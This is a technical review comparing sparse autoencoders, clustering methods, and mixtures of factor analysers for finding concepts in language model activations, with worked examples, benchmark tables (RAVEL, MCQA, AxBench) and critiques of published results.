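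The best evidence from a language model comes from Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to describe each direction. The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

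The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Four directions from a random dictionary of the same size would explain only about 5% of an unrelated 768-dimensional vector, so the latents share many components. The components also help identify what a latent represents. A language model given descriptions of one latent's components picked that latent's description from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

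The meta-SAE results show that many latents can be broken down further, but not that combining the parts was a mistake. A network that stores facts about Einstein may well have a direction for him, and that direction could overlap with the one for scientists. To find out whether it does, one would have to test whether the network uses the Einstein direction in ways that its parts don't explain. The meta-SAE can't test this because it uses only the geometry of the decoder directions.

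### Proposed remedies

Till proposed penalising cosine similarity between decoder directions. This would help with the colours and languages, where the latents for red French and red English have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and the latents for single concepts have 0. Anders and colleagues tried two versions of the penalty, and neither helped. In the plane they studied, the diagonals are perpendicular to each other, as the axes are, so the penalty is the same for both. A commenter on Till's post ran a quick test on a one-layer language model, and such a penalty lowered the reconstruction score only from 0.846 to 0.828, at about the same L0. The test didn't establish whether the new latents matched single concepts any better.

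*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) uses nested dictionaries. The first few latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger set that includes them has to do so, and so on. In the example, a dictionary of two latents does best by representing the colours. Each must stay active on every input of its colour, or the two-latent reconstruction fails. A later latent for red French would then add red a second time, so the remaining latents do better by representing language.

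The artificial test by Bussmann and colleagues used concepts arranged in a tree, where a child never occurs without its parent. It therefore provides good evidence about absorption but little about independent attributes. On Gemma-2-2B, the nested SAEs' decoder directions were less similar to one another than those of ordinary SAEs with the same L0 of 40, and their reconstruction was slightly worse. Bussmann and colleagues interpret the lower similarity as a sign of fewer combined latents, but this evidence is indirect because the network's own concept directions may overlap. On artificial data that Korznikov and colleagues built from independent concepts, nested SAEs recovered few of the true directions.

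*MetaSAEs* (2026) makes the meta-SAE part of training. It trains a much smaller SAE alongside the main one to reconstruct the main SAE's decoder directions, and adds a penalty to the main SAE's loss for each direction that the smaller one reconstructs well. For a squared error of e, the penalty is exp(−e/σ²), where σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. The penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0.37 when e equals σ². A latent for red French, which the smaller SAE could build from "red" and "French", would incur nearly the full penalty. So would a direction for Einstein that the network does use, if it were close to a sum of more common directions. The method therefore favours concepts that share few components, whether or not the network's own concepts have this property.

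### Colour pairs in Gemma-2-2B

Rumbelow tested how Exemplar Partitioning (EP) handles two concepts at once, using 300 prompts of the form "40 (blue) red". Each prompt had a number from 0 to 99 and two different colours out of red, blue and yellow, with 50 prompts for each of the six ordered colour pairs. EP grouped the final token's activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at several distance thresholds.

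To compare regions with labels, Rumbelow used the adjusted Rand index. It starts from the number of pairs of prompts that are together both in the regions and in the labels, then corrects for chance:

index = (pairs together in both − expected by chance) / (maximum − expected by chance)

The index is 1 when the two groupings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. The maximum is the mean of the number of pairs that share a region and the number that share a label.

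Suppose three regions match the three final colours, with 100 prompts in each. Then 3 × 4,950 = 14,850 pairs of prompts share a region, and 6 × 1,225 = 7,350 share one of the six ordered colour pairs. All 7,350 also share a region. There are 44,850 pairs of prompts in total, so the number expected to share both by chance is 14,850 × 7,350 / 44,850, or about 2,434. The maximum used in the index is (14,850 + 7,350) / 2 = 11,100. The adjusted Rand index is therefore (7,350 − 2,434) / (11,100 − 2,434) = 0.57. Prompts with the same colour pair are always in the same region, but the score is well below 1 because each region merges two colour pairs.

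| Regions | Index against ordered colour pairs | Index against final colour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 29 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The three regions match the final colour perfectly, and the seven regions match the ordered pairs almost perfectly. The score would be about 0.99 if six regions matched the six pairs and the seventh took three prompts from one of them. With 29 regions, EP divides prompts that have the same two colours. Rumbelow did not report a region at any threshold that grouped prompts with blue in brackets regardless of the final colour.

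In a second version with 200 prompts, yellow appeared only in brackets. The coarse setting gave two regions, one for final red and one for final blue. At a finer setting, yellow split both regions, making four, but never got a region of its own. The example has the same pattern, with language in place of the bracketed colour.

The experiment confirms the expected weakness of clustering, but only for one template and three colours, and Rumbelow did not train an SAE on the same activations. With so few combinations, an SAE might also need as many latents as there are combinations. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that a plain sum loses order, so "(blue) red" and "(red) blue" would have the same activation if the network only added the two colours. EP separated them, so the network must also encode which colour came last. If it does this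 by giving each colour one direction for each position, an SAE needs six latents for the six ordered pairs. With ten colours, it would need 20 latents for 90 pairs.

A network can also represent order by how strongly each concept is active, for example as three parts red and one part blue. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* reports that, in a toy transformer, the strengths of some latents corresponded to the order of two items. If a network does this, an SAE could describe Rumbelow's prompts with three latents, but someone who only looked at which latents were active would miss the order.

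### Reading several regions

Clustering could recover more concepts if it reported more than the nearest region. Rumbelow considers listing the n nearest regions or the distances to every region. With three regions, the nearest matched the final colour, the second-nearest matched the colour in brackets, and the third matched the absent colour. This ranking suggests that each colour's directions in the two positions overlap, because otherwise the bracketed colour would not bring the activation closer to that colour's region.

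This worked because every bracketed colour was also the final colour in other prompts, so it had a region. When yellow appeared only in brackets, the coarse setting had regions only for red and blue, so the second-nearest region to "(yellow) red" had to be blue, which isn't in the prompt. In the four-cluster example, the two clusters nearest to a red French input are red French and red English. Both are red, but they differ in language, so the input's language is left unclear.

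Being near both A and B is also different from being their sum. If A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1), their sum, (1, 1), is at distance 1 from both, but so is (0, 0), which contains neither. Adding two centroids can give the wrong answer even when an activation is very close to both. For example, the sum of the red French and red English centroids is (6, 0, 1, 1), which has twice as much red as any input and contains both languages. An SAE avoids this double counting because training fits the strengths of its latents so that their sum matches the activation.

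The full list of distances can contain much more information, but only if the clusters are fine enough. With one cluster per colour, a red French input and a red English input both have squared distances of 0.5 and 18.5 to the two centroids. With four clusters, the average squared distance from a red French input is 9 to the French centroids and 11 to the English ones. Someone can then infer the language from the distances, but only if they already know which clusters are French.

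In a large dictionary, the distances from an activation to the exemplars may preserve almost all the information in the activation. An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, and one of Rumbelow's dictionaries for layer 12 has 5,129 regions. If the exemplars point in enough different directions, the distances to all of them determine the direction of the centred activation exactly. But the 5,129 distances contain the concepts without isolating them, because none of them has to correspond to a single concept.

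Comparing neighbouring regions is more promising. Subtracting the red English centroid from the red French one gives (0, 0, 1, −1), as does subtracting the blue English centroid from the blue French one. A difference that recurs between many pairs of clusters would be evidence of a concept that the network adds to others. Rumbelow suggests subtracting a region's neighbours from its exemplar or mean and checking which words match the remainder, or asking a language model what distinguishes neighbouring regions, but has not tested either method.

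This could also reduce the number of clusters needed. For three attributes with ten values each, one starting combination and 27 others that each change one attribute would be enough to work out all the differences between values. Predicting the other 972 combinations from these would require assuming that the differences can be added together, an assumption built into SAEs from the start.

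## Concepts that fill a region or a curve instead of a line

Some concepts have a structure that a single direction can't represent. The days of the week form a cycle, so any line through them would put two neighbouring days at opposite ends. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days around a circle in calendar order. A circle needs two dimensions, and no single SAE direction or cluster can represent it, so both methods break it into pieces.

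### Seven days on a circle

Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle. K-means with seven clusters reproduces them exactly, but none of its clusters corresponds to "day of the week". With three clusters, the best solution has one group of three neighbouring days and two groups of two, which explains 70% of the variance. Seven such groupings are equally good, one for each position of the group of three, so a cluster of Friday, Saturday and Sunday might look like a concept of the weekend even though the choice of grouping is arbitrary.

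An SAE can describe the whole circle with three latents whose decoder directions are 120 degrees apart, with at most two active for any day. Two latents aren't enough because their strengths can't be negative, so they can reach only the wedge between their directions. The SAE can also use seven latents, one per day, with one active at a time. Both dictionaries reconstruct the days exactly. If one of the three directions points at Monday, the L1 penalty averages 1.64λ over the week for the three latents, compared with λ for the seven. Training therefore favours the seven latents, as it favoured a separate latent for French contracts.

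If activations also fill the arcs between the days, a sparse autoencoder with one latent active at a time needs 19 evenly spaced latents to bring the average squared error below 1% of the squared radius. K-means needs 19 centroids to do the same. A latent can represent points along a ray, while a centroid is a fixed point, but this gives the latent no advantage here because every point on the circle is the same distance from the origin.

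The methods differ more when a second cycle is present. Suppose an activation is the sum of two points, one representing a day on a circle and the other representing a month on a second circle in a separate plane.

| Exact description | Elements for days alone | Elements for days and months | Most active at once, days and months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with three latents per circle | 3 | 6 | 4 |
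| SAE with one latent per value | 7 | 19 | 2 |
| K-means | 7 | 84 | 1 |

An SAE that breaks up both circles still keeps days separate from months. K-means needs a cluster for each of the 84 combinations.

### When a concept needs more than one dimension

Some two-dimensional features can be split into simpler features that describe the data just as well. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split them into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of the first case if knowing one gives no information about the other. Dog breeds are an example of the second if each breed has its own direction and a text mentions only one breed at a time.

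A circle is irreducible because its coordinates are neither independent nor mutually exclusive. Each horizontal position allows at most two vertical positions, and most points have non-zero values for both coordinates.

Real data never fits these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned them into two scores. The separability index is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other under any rotation, so a low value suggests independent parts. The mixture index is the largest share of points that any one projection places near zero. If seven breeds have separate directions, six of them are at zero along any one breed's direction, whereas no straight line passes through more than two of seven days spaced evenly around a circle. The days in GPT-2 had a higher separability index and a lower mixture index than typical groups of latents, as expected for an irreducible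 feature.

This definition changes only one premise of the superposition model, in that it lets each feature occupy its own small subspace instead of a line. An activation is still a sum of a few features out of many.

### Recovering the circle from decoder directions

Engels and colleagues used the SAE's fragmentation of the circle to find it. They reasoned that an SAE would learn many latents in the plane of a two-dimensional feature, rather than just two, because two latents would both have to be active at once. Some of the many latents would have decoder directions that are close together. Clustering the decoder directions, rather than the activations, should therefore group these latents together.

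The simplest version of the method calculates the cosine similarity between every two decoder directions and links the pairs above a threshold. Latents connected by a chain of links form a group. For example, if each day of the week has one latent and the seven directions are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring days have a similarity of 0.62 and days three steps apart have −0.90. A threshold of 0.5 links only neighbouring days, but those links still connect all seven into one group.

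The method then runs activations through the SAE and keeps only the contributions of one group of latents, which removes most of the information about other concepts. It discards activations for which the whole group is inactive. Finally, it plots the result along its main directions of variation or applies the two scores. With published SAEs for GPT-2, the method found circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, it found circles for days and months.

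The method works only if the SAE has split the circle among enough latents. The three latents in the compact dictionary have pairwise similarities of −0.5, so the same threshold would leave them unconnected, and the method would miss the circle in the one case where the SAE had represented it efficiently.

### A ring or seven spokes

A circle in a plot could be a by-product of how often words occur together, so Engels and colleagues tested whether models use such circles. They gave models problems in modular arithmetic, such as finding which day comes a certain number of days after another. They intervened on the circular representations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that the models used them to compute the answers. They also found that Mistral's circle represented time as continuous.

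In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) moved activations in Llama-3.1-8B in small steps from the average for one day of the week to the average for the next. The probabilities of the day names changed smoothly, and they found similar changes for temperature, age, years and colours. These results show that the positions affect the output, but they are weak evidence that the network uses a continuous curve. A network's output generally changes gradually between any two nearby activations, so we would also expect a smooth change if the model stored the days as seven separate directions.

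*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) challenges the view that models represent weekdays as positions on a ring. In natural text, some weekday activations fall between two days. The model may be representing an intermediate position on the ring, or the preceding text may be moving all seven days by the same amount. In the second case, a Monday activation that has shifted towards Tuesday doesn't represent a time between the two days. To distinguish these explanations, the study collected 49,678 passages ending in a weekday and made seven versions of each, with the same preceding text and a different final day.

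The outcome affects how one should judge both methods. If the days are points on a continuous ring, an SAE with seven latents and a clustering with seven groups have both split a single concept into pieces. If each day is a separate concept with its own direction, the seven latents and seven groups are correct, and the circle only shows which days are neighbours.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

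Bhalla and colleagues use "manifold" for any curved, low-dimensional structure that activations lie on. In their model, an activation is the sum of one point from each of a few manifolds. When every manifold is a ray, their model reduces to the standard one behind SAEs.

An SAE captures a manifold if the same small group of latents reconstructs every point on it to within a chosen error ε:

‖x − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ)‖ ≤ ε

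Here x is any point on the manifold, and k is at most the number of dimensions of the flat space that contains the manifold. The flat space can have more dimensions than the manifold has degrees of freedom. A circle has one degree of freedom but needs two dimensions, and a torus has two degrees of freedom but needs four dimensions in this construction.

They prove that capture follows under three conditions. The dictionary must contain k directions that span the manifold's space, every pair of decoder directions must have an absolute cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1), and the reconstruction error must be low. The theorem assumes that the right directions are already in the dictionary, so it doesn't show that training will find them. It also replaces the SAE's encoder with an ideal one that allows negative strengths. A real SAE needs at least three latents for a circle centred on the SAE's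 fixed offset. Any three directions in a plane include a pair with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and the limit for a circle is 1/3, so the proof can't cover this case.

When an SAE has more latents than it needs to represent a manifold, it can divide the manifold among them. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch and is rarely active with the others, as when each day of the week has its own latent. In dilution, many latents cover overlapping stretches and are active together, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

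Bhalla and colleagues tested these ideas on artificial activations built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. Each activation combined four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 were active at once. Capture was best with about four active latents and worse with fewer or more. Even then it can't have been complete, because the four shapes together would need about ten active latents on average. With many active latents, the SAEs shifted to dilution.

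Researchers collected activations from Llama-3.1-8B on templates in which one quantity varied, such as "They are 40 years old." They trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 and, for each manifold, added latents one at a time in order of how much they helped explain its variance. Explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold needs, so none of the SAEs represented the manifold with a compact group of latents. The researchers classify this as dilution.

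For the years, some latents were active every ten years and tracked the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. A person reading the top examples of a last-digit latent might describe it as "years ending in 7", which is accurate but doesn't reveal the timeline. For the days, the most active latent changed from one day to the next, so the SAE divided the plane into regions much as clustering would.

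### Latents that are active together or never together

If single latents describe only fragments, a researcher has to find the groups. Bhalla and colleagues argue that decoder directions are an unreliable guide, for the reason the three-latent circle illustrates, and use patterns of activity instead. They record only whether each latent is on (s = 1) or off (s = −1), then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for interacting magnets. It assigns each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

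exp(h₁s₁ + h₂s₂ + … + J₁₂s₁s₂ + J₁₃s₁s₃ + …)

Each h accounts for how often one latent is active. Each J measures whether two latents are active together more or less often than expected, given all the others. Capture should give positive values of J within a group, because its latents are active together. Shattering should give negative values, because the latent for Monday is off when the one for Tuesday is on. Dilution should give a mixture. Grouping latents by the size of J, regardless of sign, therefore works for both capture and shattering. Dilution doesn't produce such well-defined groups, so the team also checks that the activity of each candidate group varies along only a few dimensions.

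To compare this with other measures, the team took the three latents that best matched each of the colour, day and temperature manifolds. The Ising model separated the three groups most clearly, as did a simpler measure, how often one latent is active when another is. Cosine similarity between decoder directions did not. This conflicts with cosine similarity's success in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, but the new test used only nine latents, which the team had selected with labels.

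The team also ran the Ising method without labels on one SAE. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues call such searches a workaround, because latents that belong to several manifolds blur the groups.

Mutual exclusion is also hard to detect for rare latents. If two independent latents are each active on 1% of tokens, they should be active together about 100 times in a million tokens, so finding no overlap is evidence that they exclude each other. If each is active on one token in 10,000, the expected number is 0.01, so finding no overlap is almost no evidence of exclusion.

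### What each encoder assumes

The shape of the pieces depends on the SAE's encoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out the region of activation space where a latent can be active and argues that the latent can isolate a concept only if the concept fits that region.

A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. Suppose three concepts lie in the same direction at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. One latent can isolate the nearest and another the farthest, but no single latent can isolate the middle one.

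In a TopK SAE, a latent is active only if it is among the k largest, so its region can be more complicated. Hindupur and colleagues describe these regions as pyramids that separate concepts by angle, which would put all three concepts in the example in the same region. Their description fits an encoder without offsets. With suitable offsets, a TopK SAE with one active latent can imitate k-means and so separate all three. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends partly on what training finds.

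Another problem is that TopK fixes the number of active latents, k. If one concept varies along six dimensions and another along 126, no single k suits both.

The team tested both problems on artificial clusters. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU SAE latents had an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most about 0.5 for a cluster that no straight line could separate. TopK SAEs scored about the same on both clusters, and rather poorly. In 128 dimensions, with clusters that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 or 126 dimensions, TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the number of dimensions the cluster varied along. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for clusters that varied along more dimensions.

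### An encoder built on distances

Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle both problems. Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space. The encoder computes the squared distance from the activation to every prototype, multiplies the distances by a negative number so that smaller distances give higher scores, and applies sparsemax, which subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero. The amount subtracted is whatever makes the results add up to 1.

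Suppose the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.2, 0.5 and 2. If the encoder multiplies them by −1, the scores are −0.2, −0.5 and −2. Adding 0.85 and setting negative results to 0 gives strengths of 0.65, 0.35 and 0. If the encoder multiplies the distances by −10 instead, the strengths are 1, 0 and 0. The number of active latents varies with the input, and each latent is active only in a local region, so SpaDE can isolate the middle of three concepts in a row.

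With the larger multiplier, SpaDE assigns the activation entirely to its nearest prototype, as k-means does. Its training penalty multiplies each strength by the squared distance to the prototype, so with one active latent the penalty equals the k-means error. SpaDE is close to soft clustering with most shares set to zero. The main difference is that SpaDE learns a separate decoder, so the vector it adds for a latent can differ from the prototype.

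SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 of 1 on both clusters in the plane, on parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and on a few of ten image classes in DINOv2, a vision model. All of these tests used concepts that exclude one another, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. Each word in the grammar has one part of speech and each image has one class, so clustering should do well on them.

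Because SpaDE's strengths add up to 1, it also shares soft clustering's difficulty with concepts that occur together. Bhalla and colleagues prove a related result for any method that describes activations as weighted averages of points. If two manifolds always contribute to an activation, points that cover their combinations well cannot also lie close to either manifold alone. In their comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, while most of the standard SAEs explained about 85%.

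### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, keep the regions of clustering but describe the variation inside each one. They use a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s. Within a region, the model is

x = c + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z₁₀w₁₀ + noise

Here c is the region's centroid, and the ten vectors w, called loadings, are directions in which its members vary. The coordinates z give an activation's position along each loading. Each region has its own loadings, whereas any input can activate any SAE latent. MFA resembles the clustering with local principal components that Budd and colleagues proved optimal for a fixed partition, except that MFA learns the regions and directions together.

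The model treats each z as a normally distributed number with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise as independent in each coordinate. A region is then a Gaussian cloud that is long in some directions and thin in others, with covariance

C = WWᵀ + Ψ

where the columns of W are the loadings and Ψ contains the noise variances, which all regions share.

Shafran and colleagues start by running k-means on 4 million activations and using its centroids as the first values of c. All regions begin with equal weight, random loadings and noise variances of 1. Training then adjusts everything by gradient descent to make the observed activations as probable as possible, minimising the average of

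−log(π₁p₁(x) + π₂p₂(x) + π₃p₃(x) + …)

where π is a region's weight and p is its probability density at x. They trained models with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 million activations per model. Starting from random centroids instead of k-means gave a worse fit.

To assign an activation, the model calculates each region's share of the total probability:

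share of region k = πₖpₖ(x) / (π₁p₁(x) + π₂p₂(x) + π₃p₃(x) + …)

This can give a different answer from the nearest centroid. Suppose one region has its centroid at (10, 0) and a loading of (0, 3), which stretches it vertically. Another has its centroid at (10, 8) and a loading of (1, 0). The noise variances are 1 and the weights are equal. K-means would assign an activation at (11, 5) to the second region, because its squared distance to that centroid is 10, compared with 26 to the first. MFA gives the first region a probability of 90%, because a vertical distance of 5 is more common in that region than a vertical distance of 3 is in the second. MFA therefore largely avoids the difficulty k-means has with a broad group next to a tight one.

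The model then estimates the coordinates inside the region. In the example, z is 1.5, so the reconstructed activation is (10, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 3) = (10, 4.5). The second coordinate is less than 5 because the model treats part of the distance as noise.

One MFA region could contain the entire circle of days, with its centroid in the middle and two loadings spanning the plane. But a Gaussian cloud is densest at its centre, where there are no days. By a rough calculation, seven regions make the activations more probable than one region does whenever the spread around each day, in each direction, is less than about 0.29 of the circle's radius. Given enough regions, MFA will therefore also break the circle into pieces, unless the spread is larger than that.

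### What the regions contain

Shafran and colleagues found some narrow regions, such as one for the word "National". Its centroid made words such as "Association" and "Museum" more likely, and separate loadings favoured sports leagues and government committees. Other regions were broad, such as one for film genres. Regions in Gemma tended to correspond to individual words, and those in Llama to themes.

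Larger concepts often covered several regions. In one group, for example, neighbouring regions for emotions such as happiness and surprise formed a wider theme. A language model compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours and found that 61% shared a theme with at least one of them. Without the figure for randomly chosen regions, it is hard to tell how much of this is due to proximity.

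Individual loadings need cautious interpretation because rotating a region's loadings within the space they span doesn't change the model's probabilities. Only the space as a whole is well defined. Local directions also have to be learned again in each region, whereas an SAE learns a direction once. For example, if MFA divides text by colour and describes language through loadings, it has to learn the difference between French and English separately in the red and blue regions. The MFA model with 32,000 regions has about 352,000 vectors in total, compared with about 65,000 latents in the Gemma SAE and 131,000 in the Llama SAE used for steering.

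The table shows the mean squared reconstruction error at the four layers, with 32,000 regions or clusters.

| Model and layer | SAE | MFA | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

Shafran and colleagues write that the SAEs had the lowest error in every setting, but by their own measurements this is false at two of the four layers. At layer 8 of Llama, even k-means had less than a quarter of the SAE's error. That SAE may fit these activations badly, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about regions and directions in general. Bhalla and colleagues found a weaker result for MFA, which explained about 55% of the variance at layer 19 of the same model.

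### Interpretable shares of 0.96 and 0.29

To compare how readable the descriptions are, Shafran and colleagues split activations into the parts that each method adds together. For MFA there are two parts, the centroid and the total offset from it. For an SAE, each active latent contributes one part. They judged each part interpretable or not and calculated

interpretable share = total length of interpretable parts / total length of all parts

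The average was 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for SAEs, using 50 activations for each method, but these scores come from different tests. For MFA's local offset, graduate students looked at the activation's nearest neighbours within the region and the region's most distant members, and judged whether the neighbours shared a clear concept that the distant members lacked. For SAE latents, a language model judged whether an existing description from Neuronpedia, a public database, was relevant to the text. A meaningful latent with a poor description therefore counted against the SAE, whereas the MFA test didn't rely on existing descriptions.

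The measure also favours methods with few parts. A k-means description has only one part, the centroid, so it would score 1 whenever the cluster had a recognisable theme, no matter how much of the activation the centroid left out. Shafran and colleagues did not report this baseline. A centroid also includes the offset shared by all activations, unless it is subtracted first, and this makes an interpretable part longer. The SAE's fixed offset doesn't count as a part. The result does support the narrower claim that an MFA description is short and usually has a recognisable theme.

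### RAVEL and MCQA

Two tasks from a public benchmark test whether the parts correspond to something the model uses. In RAVEL, a method has to locate an attribute of an entity, such as its continent, and change the model's answer by replacing that part of the activation. In MCQA, it has to locate the pointer to the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. For both the SAEs and MFA, a procedure called desiderata-based masking (DBM) uses labels to learn which elements to replace. The table gives accuracy in per cent and also includes principal components (PCA), DBM as a supervised baseline, and DAS, which uses labels to learn the directions themselves.

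| Model and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
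| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAEs on all eight tasks. However, Shafran and colleagues trained new MFAs on the benchmark's training examples, with only 25 to 250 regions, and reported the scores from the best settings. They took the SAE scores from the benchmark's paper. An SAE trained on general text has to divide its dictionary among everything in that text, whereas these MFAs could specialise in the task.

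On Gemma, restricting the choice to centroids left the RAVEL scores almost unchanged, at 86, 64 and 59, but cut MCQA from 80 to 39. Replacing the mixture with a single factor analyser, which has one centre and one set of loadings for all activations, matched MFA on RAVEL but scored only 35 on MCQA in both models. The RAVEL results therefore give no evidence that dividing the space into regions helps. On MCQA, MFA's performance in Gemma depended on both the regions and the variation inside them. In Llama, MFA still did worse than PCA on MCQA.

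### Steering towards a place or along a direction

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether the elements can control what a model writes. For MFA, they moved the activation part of the way to a centroid:

new activation = (1 − α)x + αc

For SAEs, the intervention added a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the activation, giving x + αd. Every prompt was "I think that". A language model rated the continuations for fluency and for how well they matched the description of the centroid or latent, and the final score combined the two ratings at the best value of α. The experiment used a sample of 250 centroids or latents per model and layer.

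MFA's median score was about twice that of the SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, although layer 8 of Llama was an exception. The gain came from closer matches to the descriptions, and fluency was slightly lower on average. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than either method.

The two interventions differ because moving 80% of the way to a centroid removes 80% of the original activation, including anything the prompt contributed. The test prompt, "I think that", contributes very little, so this loss barely affects the result. In a longer text, steering towards a region for French legal documents could overwrite the subject as well as the language.

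In a separate sample of 100 elements from layer 18 of Gemma, the average scores depended heavily on which of the two interventions was used.

| Intervention | MFA centroids | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Move towards the element | 0.24 | 0.177 |
| Add the element | 0.124 | 0.195 |

With each method's better intervention, MFA scored 0.24 and the SAE 0.195, and individual scores varied by about 0.2 in both groups. The SAE scored higher when both methods added their elements to the activation. Centroids seem to work as points to move an activation to, while decoder directions work better as vectors to add to it.

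## Tests against labelled concepts and against random baselines

To test an unlabelled dictionary on a known concept, researchers first have to choose which element to test. AxBench, a public benchmark for concept detection, provides labelled texts for this. It covers 500 concepts, such as "references to debugging processes and tools". Each concept has 144 training texts and 72 test texts, and half of the texts in each set contain the concept. Researchers calculate every element's AUROC on the training texts, choose the element with the highest, and report its AUROC on the test texts.

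### Why larger dictionaries have an advantage

The AUROC of an element unrelated to the concept varies around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 on 144 texts. The best of 5,796 such elements would typically reach 0.68 in training, but only about 0.5 on new texts.

Testing on new texts corrects for this luck, but not for random elements that happen to be useful. A random direction usually overlaps slightly with the concept's direction, and this overlap still helps it detect the concept in new texts. Suppose activations vary equally in 100 dimensions, and texts with the concept differ from the others by an average of four standard deviations along the concept's direction. A random direction with a typical cosine similarity of 0.1 has an AUROC of 0.61, but the best of many random directions does much better.

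| Number of elements | Best training score if all are unrelated to the concept | Best score on new texts if all are random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 226 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 5,796 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 16,384 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

The exact values depend on the assumed dimensions and separation, but in any such case, a dictionary that learned nothing about the concept could get a high test score.

### EP and SAE latents on AxBench

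Rumbelow tested Exemplar Partitioning (EP) on AxBench, using layer 20 of the instruction-tuned model Gemma-2-2B-it. A text's score for a region was the highest cosine similarity between any of the text's tokens and the region's representative, which was either the exemplar or the mean of the region's members. The other scores come from AxBench's published results.

| Method | What the labels do | Mean AUROC |
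|---|---|---|
| Difference between the means of texts with and without the concept | Build the direction | 0.946 |
| Linear probe | Train the classifier | 0.946 |
| EP, 5,796 region means | Choose the region | 0.937 |
| Bag of words | Train the classifier | 0.931 |
| SAE, 16,384 latents | Choose the latent | 0.911 |
| EP, 5,796 exemplars | Choose the region | 0.832 |
| SAE, latent paired with the concept in advance | Nothing | 0.755 |

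EP's region means ranked a text with the concept and a text without it in the wrong order 6.3% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the SAE latents. The difference in training data might explain EP's lead, since EP used the Pile and the SAE used text resembling Gemma's own training data. Dictionary size can't explain it, because EP had about a third as many candidates.

The score of 0.937 is the best of ten settings, which combine five distance thresholds with two kinds of representative. Choosing the best setting by its test score inflates the result only slightly, because the average over 500 concepts has little random variation. Region means beat the SAE's 0.911 at four of the five thresholds, but exemplars beat it at only one. The advantage therefore depends on using means, although Rumbelow had reasons to avoid them when building the regions.

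The test also counts only similarity to a region's representative, so a text can score highly even if none of its tokens belong to that region. EP's result is therefore evidence that region means make good directions for detecting concepts, but it provides little evidence about whether the boundaries between regions correspond to anything.

Similarity also has a technical advantage over the strength of an SAE latent, which is exactly zero on most tokens. If a latent is zero throughout two texts, they tie and the pair counts only half. Similarities almost never tie, so even a weak similarity can help rank the texts.

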